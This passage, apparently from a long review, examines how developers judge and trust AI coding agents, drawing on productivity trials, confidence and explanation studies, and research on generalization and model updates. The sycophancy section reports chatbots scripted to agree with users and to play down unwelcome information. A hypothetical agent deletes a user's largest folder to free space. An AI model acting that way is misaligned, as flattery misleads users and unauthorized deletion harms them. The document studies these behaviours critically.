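Developers also have to judge how much time an agent saves after counting the time they spend checking its work. An early 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, became the standard evidence that they judge this badly. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster. On average, they overestimated the time saved by 40 percentage points.

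The 19% figure comes from a trial of tools that are now long out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

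METR considers even these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, which would have shown a large saving. Others declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but its data are only weak evidence of how much.

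Other measures also have gaps. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, notes that some field experiments on AI assistance found no significant change in the number of completed pull requests, while another found a significant rise. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculates that coding agents would then have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. That condition is doubtful, since 65% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

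People's estimates of how much AI speeds them up have grown as the tools have improved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest, because AI also speeds up tasks that people would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken her two days, but she would not have built it without AI.

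METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned caution from the first trial, or they may have given that trial too much weight. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could see public results from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. So people's sense of how much faster they work still needs checking against results, even though the slowdown of 2025 no longer fairly describes work with agents.

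### Why surveys of trust give different answers

Stated trust depends just as much on the question asked. In *93% of developers use AI coding tools*, Dubach cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 46% of developers did not trust the output of AI tools. Because the question was general, we can't tell which output they had in mind. When Wu and colleagues asked about particular activities, 53% of developers gave their agents a high degree of autonomy in testing but only 34% in planning.

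How often these developers asked for limits on their agents depended on how the question was worded. Ninety of them answered two open questions. When asked what would make them grant more autonomy, 32% wanted firmer limits on what the agent could do. When asked for the one thing they would fix or add, 12% mentioned such limits, perhaps partly because they could name only one thing. About as many people asked for reliability in both cases (64% and 61%). A survey with only the second question would have made limits look like a minor concern, although many of these developers wanted them before granting more autonomy.

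## Do confidence scores, explanations and warnings improve people's judgement?

Designers often show people extra information alongside an AI's work, such as a confidence score, an explanation or a warning. This can help people tell correct work from incorrect work, or it can just raise or lower their trust overall, so that they accept more of both or less of both.

A fixed warning, such as the notice under many chatbots that AI can make mistakes, doesn't show which results are wrong. At best it prompts people to check, but participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the silent defects despite a general warning.

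### Confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can use the probability of the chosen option to measure the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) tested how much of the model's confidence the text conveys. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. People read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

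The researchers measured discrimination by comparing the ratings of correct and incorrect answers, as Rabanser and colleagues did for agents. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but people's estimates scored only 59% or 60%. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Another 179 people read altered explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths. People were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should be. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

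Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. People's calibration and discrimination were both better in this subset than with the original explanations. This was a simulation, since nobody used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

Better judgement did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer had been right in 39% of those cases. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know what to replace it with. A developer using an agent is better off, because she can reject a doubtful patch and ask for another without knowing how to write it herself.

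Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, showed them an AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and let them change their answers. They scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched whether the AI was right, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On the seven puzzles where the label was misleading, their accuracy rose by only 2 points.

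The 20-point gain is close to a best case because the fitting labels were never wrong. Fregosi and colleagues call these labels "well-calibrated", but advice with a calibrated score of 90% would still be wrong one time in ten. Every participant also saw a mix of fitting and misleading labels, so nobody used a well-calibrated system. The two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, which could account for part of the difference.

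The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are justified. Participants rated the AI's usefulness at 2.48 out of 4 when it expressed high confidence and 1.87 when it expressed low confidence. Whether the label was justified made much less difference (2.21 when it was, 2.09 when it wasn't).

Real confidence scores are less helpful than scripted ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before accepting or rejecting each answer. The table shows the estimated acceptance rates.

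| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.31 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.22 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.30 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 0.31 |

None of the displays made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. People did worse when shown a single confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. Highlighting words made people accept more of both the correct and the incorrect answers, which is surprising because the highlights were meant to signal doubt.

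People checked less when they saw a score for each step. They clicked a link for only 32% of their answers, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores in place of outside sources. People were about as accurate with the scores as without them (65% against 66%), so the checks they skipped may not have helped much.

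The scores probably failed because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Scores help people spot wrong answers only to the extent that wrong answers get lower scores, and agents' confidence is a poor guide to their failures on open-ended tasks. Hedged language has a similar problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy.

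### Explanations

An explanation should help if it exposes the flaw in a wrong answer. But a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and a reader who can't check the answer may not notice the error.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers in that position. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but could rarely solve the problems, which came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one of the following: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of that trace, an explanation written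 afterwards in favour of the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

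In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the trace accepted more correct answers and no more incorrect ones, so they told right from wrong as well as people who read arguments for and against the answer. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against really improved this ability. Arguments for the answer alone raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers, though more for correct ones. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily move it by five points, and the ranking of the four explanations is uncertain.

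Even the best groups accepted about half of the wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, all five groups would have done better to reject every answer.

People's opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to its value. They found the one-sided explanations helpful in 83% of cases and the traces in only 57%, although the traces were at least as useful for judging answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and 56% of their judgements were right, compared with 67% when they didn't find it helpful. A trace that makes no sense to the reader may be a useful warning sign.

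An explanation can also have no measurable effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 both with and without an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. (Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do is a separate question.)

### Known limitations

Telling people where a system fails should make them more careful in those cases. Ventura and colleagues tested this with their skin-lesion classifier by varying what participants learned before they started. One group saw no examples of the system's output. A second group saw two confident outputs, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the output a lot.

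This disclosure did not lower trust. The group that saw the examples with the disclosure had an average trust in the outputs of 73 out of 100, about 6 points higher than the group that saw no examples. The group that saw the same examples without the disclosure averaged 71, which wasn't significantly different from 73, so most of the increase may have come from the examples rather than from the makers' openness about the system's faults.

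To measure calibration, the researchers compared each person's average trust with six measures of the system's performance. The last group's calibration differed significantly from that of the group with no examples on three of the six measures. The set of fifteen cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the introductions added about 3%.

Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the outputs were, but a simpler explanation is that trust ratings changed little between sets. Someone who gives every output a trust rating of 70 will be perfectly calibrated on a set where the system is 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it is 50% accurate, even if they notice no difference in quality. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust.

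Calibration didn't improve over the fifteen cases either, which isn't surprising because participants never found out which outputs were correct. The study compared averages, so it can't show whether the disclosure helped people distrust the outputs that were wrong.

### Plans and checkpoints

Agents can present a plan before they act, which gives people another chance to judge. He and colleagues found that letting people edit such plans didn't improve their judgement, but the plans in that experiment were plain lists of steps. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a tool that makes a coding agent's plan easier to question. The plan lists the agent's assumptions and marks which ones rest on evidence from the code. It also gives the reasons for important decisions and the tests the finished work must pass. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a test,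 and the agent starts work only after she accepts the plan.

Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. The developers made 20 requests for tests or evidence with Waypoint, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7.

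The 16 participants' trust rose from 3.25 to 3.81 out of 5, and their willingness to let the agent carry out the plan alone rose from 3.38 to 3.88. Fifteen thought Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. But their scores on a short quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly, so they may have felt they understood more than they did.

Higher trust would be appropriate if Waypoint also made the agent more reliable, and there is some evidence that it did. When agents later carried out all 32 plans without human help, they followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. The requests weren't the same in the two conditions, so the comparison is rough. Waypoint made no difference on the researchers' main tests, because every program passed, including 16 that agents wrote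 without a plan. However, these tests missed some failures. For example, one program passed even though the agent had skipped the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

The study can't show whether Waypoint helps developers reject a bad plan, because Felder and colleagues didn't insert any. To find out, researchers would have to mix flawed plans with sound ones and count how many of each the developers stopped.

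### Flattery and agreement

An AI's manner can also change how much people trust it, even though manner carries no information about the quality of the AI's work. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all built on GPT-4o with the same background information. Two of the chatbots paid compliments, and two were neutral in tone. In each pair, one chatbot kept presenting both sides, while the other shifted its position to match the user's.

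Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Kept presenting both sides | Shifted to agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

A chatbot seemed less genuine when it both flattered people and adopted their view. When it agreed without flattery, it seemed more genuine than one that kept giving both sides. In a statistical model linking these ratings to trust, agreement without flattery raised trust, while agreement with flattery lowered it. Compliments also had a separate positive effect on trust, because they made the chatbot seem more like a person.

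The effects were small: tone and agreement together explained about 2% of the variation in authenticity, and the link between authenticity and trust is a correlation. The direction is still worrying because the researchers had instructed the agreeable chatbots to play down whatever the user didn't want to hear. People who talked to the one with a neutral tone therefore got a less complete picture, yet they found that chatbot more authentic. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that this form of influence is much harder to detect than flattery.

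Suppose our developer tells her agent that the export bug must come from the date format. She may become suspicious if the agent calls this a brilliant idea, but she may trust it more if it calmly agrees and writes a patch for the date format, even though it has only repeated her guess.

### Rejecting more wrong work without rejecting more correct work

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill with AI, argues that a test of whether people catch an AI's errors must also measure whether they leave its correct work alone. Tests of confidence scores, explanations and warnings must also measure both.

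Suppose that one of these raises the acceptance rate by Δ*c* for correct work and Δ*w* for incorrect work. If the agent's success rate is *s*, accepting correct work gains 1 point and accepting incorrect work loses *L* points, the average change per task is

change in score = *s*Δ*c* − (1 − *s*)*L*Δ*w*

Highlighting uncertain words raised acceptance by 5.9 percentage points for correct answers and 5.6 for incorrect ones. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time and accepting correct work gained 1 point, the same changes would raise the average score by about 0.05 points per task when accepting incorrect work lost 1 point, but lower it slightly when it lost 10. A general rise in trust therefore helps only when the agent is reliable enough and its mistakes do little enough harm. If people accept more correct work and less incorrect work, they benefit at any success rate, however harmful the mistakes.

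Hiding the AI's answer can deprive people of good advice without detectably protecting them from bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Others worked on parts of each problem without seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on questions the AI had got right, and not significantly different on those it had got wrong.

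Giving people something to check is more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to rely on correct ones and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. A source can help because people may see that it doesn't support a wrong answer. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a test that fails if the patch is wrong.

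When people can't check an answer, showing them arguments for and against it is the best candidate so far. In Palod and colleagues' study, these arguments raised acceptance of correct answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones by 7 points, compared with showing the answer alone. But among participants who said they already knew the solution, 62% of judgements were right with the arguments and 80% with the answer alone. About 29% of the answers these participants accepted were wrong in either case, so the extra mistakes apparently came from rejecting correct answers. These subgroups were small, but a good argument against a correct answer may mislead people who would otherwise have recognised it as correct.

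## How do people infer where else an AI will succeed?

Confidence scores and explanations come with a result, so they can help only after someone has given the AI the task. When people decide whether to give it the task, often their only evidence is how the AI did on something else. The developer has seen her agent fix forty bugs. If she now wants to move her customer records to a new database, she has to guess whether an agent that is good at fixing bugs is also good at moving data.

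Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. To measure it, they first ask a person how likely a model *f* is to answer a question *x* correctly. This is her prior belief, b(x | f). They then show her how the model answered another question, x′, and ask about *x* again, which gives her posterior belief, b(x | x′, f). The change in belief is

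Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose the developer gives her agent a 60% chance of moving the records correctly. She then sees it get a simple database query wrong and lowers her estimate to 35%, a change of −25 points. If she had seen it write a bad poem, she might have stayed at 60%, a change of zero.

### Better on every question, worse in use

A benchmark contains the same questions for every model. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define

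performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f)

where h(x | f) is the share of uses that go to question *x*, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In a benchmark score, a fixed share p(x) takes the place of h(x | f).

In their example, two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Users work out that Model 1 is good only for arithmetic and use it only for that. They assume that Model 2 can do all of mathematics and use it equally for arithmetic and both kinds of calculus.

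| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Correct in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: share of uses | 100% | – | – | 100% |
| Model 2: share of uses | 33% | 33% (all wrong) | 33% | 67% |

Model 2 is at least as good on every question, yet a third of the answers people get from it are wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that when one model is at least as good as another on every question, people can still get worse answers from the better model, as long as it fails on some question and the weaker one succeeds on some question. In the proof, people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only one it gets right. Nobody uses models like that, so the proof can't show how often people get worse answers from a better model.

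A model with a lower percentage of correct answers also isn't always less useful. Suppose people have 100 questions in each subject, and Model 1 gives them 100 correct answers while Model 2 gives them 200 correct and 100 wrong. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers do no harm, Model 2 is twice as useful. If a wrong answer loses one point, the models tie at 100. If it loses ten points, Model 2 scores 200 − 1,000 = −800.

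### What people generalize from

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about unnamed, hypothetical language models from online participants, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. A pilot showed that most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would, and mostly used those. The data can therefore be used to study how people generalize, but they overstate how often people do so.

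People's generalizations were fairly predictable. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted more changes after wrong answers (46% on average) than after right ones (32%). For example, people who see a model get a basic question about colour right are unlikely to change their minds about its ability in chemistry, but they may well do so if it gets the question wrong. One participant explained a judgement with "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

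People can badly misjudge where else an AI will succeed. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident of a correct answer to a basic arithmetic question, but the model Llama-2 70B got that question wrong. The same model kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match, but failed at an almost identical problem.

### Did larger models mislead people more?

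The researchers then compared predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. A model scores higher when people are predicted to believe the answers it gets right and doubt those it gets wrong. When mistakes are more serious, doubt about wrong answers gets more weight, and a user should be surer before relying on the model. The table shows the scores of the largest model and one of the smallest.

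| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-4 | GPT-4's rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 | First |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 | First |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | Joint fifth |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 | Last |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes are costly, larger models can do worse because people become overconfident in them. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. At the 99% level, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. That doubt was just under 40% for all eight models. GPT-4's failures were only about one percentage point harder to foresee than Alpaca's, and the scores come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

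The researchers also divide each model's score by a total that depends on how many mistakes that model made, so a model doesn't score better just for making fewer mistakes. The result therefore suggests that people were no better at foreseeing the failures of a more capable model, but it doesn't establish that a cautious user would get more wrong answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca.

All eight models date from 2023, and there seems to be no published repeat of the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, or with agents. The best models of late 2026 still get some questions wrong that most people find easy, so a mismatch is still possible. But people have had three more years to learn what AI is like, and Vafa and colleagues expected the human generalization function to change with experience.

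### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

People seem to generalize better about each other than about AI. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues showed participants answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without revealing whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants' confidence matched people's later answers more closely than it matched language models' later answers.

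Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation they call human projection. When we judge a person's ability in mathematics, we usually assume that she has an overall level of ability and that the same problems are hard for everyone. Failing an easy problem is then strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. School tests rely on similar assumptions, which work well enough for people but mislead us about an AI if different problems are hard for it.

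Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its success rate was about the same on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its results overestimated it on the easiest problems, expecting about 90% success, and underestimated it on the hardest, expecting about 65%.

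Participants also learned from single answers as projection predicts. By the researchers' estimates, a success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on a problem that 7% fail. The effect was weaker for failures, with failure on an easy problem lowering expectations about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

As questions got harder, expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as expectations of a random person. But among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, expectations of a random person fell at nearly the same rate as expectations of ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

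That is a sensible first guess for someone who knows little about AI, but it does more damage if people keep believing it after seeing evidence against it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether they do in a second experiment. Participants chose whether to give each of 60 problems to a random person or an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best strategy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would give an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people.

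When the AI had a name, a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% made the best choice. Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier, larger sample, fewer participants also used the AI for everything when it was presented as a black box, but no more of them made the best choice. The researchers had not labelled the problems in that sample as grade-school or high-school level, and many participants misjudged which ones people find hard.

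Projection can also discourage people from using a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly good. Some of these answers were misunderstandings that a person might have made, and others were stranger. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable error, while advice on baby food would be a strange one. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

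With an agent, a strange error may deserve more attention than it did here. If the developer's agent deletes the largest folder to make space, she would be right to conclude that it doesn't choose which files to delete as a colleague would, and to keep it away from her files. She would be projecting if she also concluded that it must be bad at programming.

### One assistant for many tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines what happens when people use one AI for several kinds of work. In the study, 240 Americans worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in varying order. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on the picture questions. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered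 on their own or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. These estimates largely determined whether they let the AI answer.

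Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The same system does all three tasks, so doing well on one is some evidence about the others unless the abilities are unrelated. The finding also seems to conflict with that of Vafa and colleagues, whose participants mostly ignored answers to unrelated questions. But participants in the Vafa study had seen one answer from an unnamed model, whereas those in the Biswas study had seen ten from an assistant they were still using. Some people may also be more optimistic about AI in general, although the statistical analysis partly accounts for that.

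People using agents have to guess how the system works as well as what it is good at. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used an agent tried two, Operator and Manus. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they began with only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. They might easily have blamed the failure on the agent's ability when it came from their mistaken belief about how to instruct it.

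### Learning where a system errs

With enough experience, people can learn where a system fails instead of guessing. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied which patterns of error are easy to learn. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. Workers had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

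In one worker's task, the AI, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to distrust it on those too, but made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

Workers scored lower when Marvin's errors followed two rules (such as red squares and small circles) than when they followed one. They also generally scored lower when the objects had more features. Randomness made learning harder too. If Marvin was wrong about most small circles but never about anything else, workers still improved over time. If it was wrong about 85% of small circles and 15% of everything else, they hardly improved, and only about half of their choices were the best ones. This may be partly because accepting a verdict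 on anything but a small circle then earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so workers who always pressed the button gave up very little.

These results probably overstate how well people learn when an AI will fail, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. Marvin's users also found out after every decision whether it had been right. A developer may not learn of an agent's mistake until weeks later, and her tasks differ in far more ways than size, shape and colour. If her agent also fails at random on tasks it can usually do, its errors resemble the pattern that workers hardly learned.

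### When an update changes the errors

An update can make what people have learned about an AI's errors wrong. Bansal and colleagues describe a related experiment of theirs in which a more accurate version of an AI made the human-AI team perform worse, because the new version made errors where people had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose the developer's agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and the 20 it fails are the database tasks. She has learned this, so she does the database tasks herself and accepts the agent's results on the rest. An update then raises its success rate to 90%. It now gets 15 of the database tasks right, but fails 5 of the 80 tasks it used to get right. If she keeps dividing the work the same way, she accepts 75 correct results and 5 wrong ones, and gains nothing from the improvement on database tasks. With 1 point for accepting a correct result and −10 for accepting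 a wrong one, her total falls from 80 to 75 − 50 = 25.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such new failures "negative flips". The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, here 5/80, or about 6%. An increase in average accuracy can hide these flips. The paper found no signal available when a model answers that identifies them universally, so users can't count on a warning sign in the answer.

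The size of an update offers some guidance. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied the effects of swapping a newer model into a system that judges whether documents are relevant to a search. Major updates could cause severe losses of ability, while minor ones within a generation could be more stable. But one method of judging relevance gave more volatile results on individual documents after minor updates.

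Updates also come quickly. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of its Gemini Flash model within three and a half months in 2026, about one every five weeks. A developer who gives her agent ten tasks every working day would assign 250 in five weeks. If the agent fails at 2% of them and she notices every failure, she sees about five before the next version arrives.

She must also decide how much to rely on her experience with the old version. Suppose it succeeded at 95 of 100 tasks, and the new version fails at 3 of the first 10. If she treats them as the same agent, its success rate is 102 out of 110, or 93%. If she ignores the old version, the rate is 70%. With the same scoring as before, the threshold for accepting work unchecked is about 91%, so she would accept everything at the first rate and check everything at the second. The best estimate probably lies in between, but it depends on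 how much the two versions have in common, which she can't observe.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that AI developers train new versions to avoid errors on cases the old version got right. Users can't do that, but they can keep a set of past tasks with known results and rerun it after each update. They would need to run each task several times. An unchanged agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would fail at about 10% of its earlier successes on a single rerun, and a user could easily blame the update. The set should also include tasks the old version failed at. Otherwise, a user who does all the database work herself because the old version couldn't might keep doing it after the agent has learned to do most of it.

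## Can people predict what an AI will do?

A developer can guess that her agent will fail at a task without knowing what it will do instead. The human generalization function describes people's beliefs about whether an AI will be right, but she also needs to predict what the agent will do, such as which files it will delete if the disk fills up again. Simulatability is how accurately a person can predict a model's output on a new input.

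### How the test works

The usual test has four steps:

1. A participant sees an input, the model's output and perhaps an explanation of that output.
2. The researchers change the input.
3. The participant predicts what the model will output now.
4. The researchers run the model on the changed input and compare.

Researchers call the changed input a counterfactual. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which a model has answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants must predict its answer if somebody first gave the Oscars the size, shape and weight of standard pins. They must predict what the model will say, even if they think it is wrong.

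In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed evaluating explanations with tests of this kind. Hase and Bansal (2020) used such tests to find out which explanations help people predict a model's behavior.

People can often predict a model's output without reading an explanation. They may assume that the answer won't change, or that the model will give the answer they consider correct. If they predict 60% of the outputs correctly without an explanation and 68% with one, the explanation adds 8 percentage points. To measure this difference, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses two phases. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and then also sees the explanation.

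Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Here the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.40, or 20%. This measure becomes unstable when people already predict well. A rise in accuracy from 96% to 97% is 25% of the possible gain, but it is only one more correct prediction in 100.

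The result also depends on how far the researchers change the input. Predicting the same answer again usually works after a tiny change, but a large change may test something the explanation never covered. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from Chen and colleagues (2024), in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person also has to know what weight it gives a dollar bill.

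### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers changed each of 50 questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a follow-up question, and the other four changes followed fixed rules. Participants had to choose yes or no even when they had no idea.

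| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a follow-up | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a follow-up | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a follow-up | 58% | 58% |
| An "if" clause reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Extra facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

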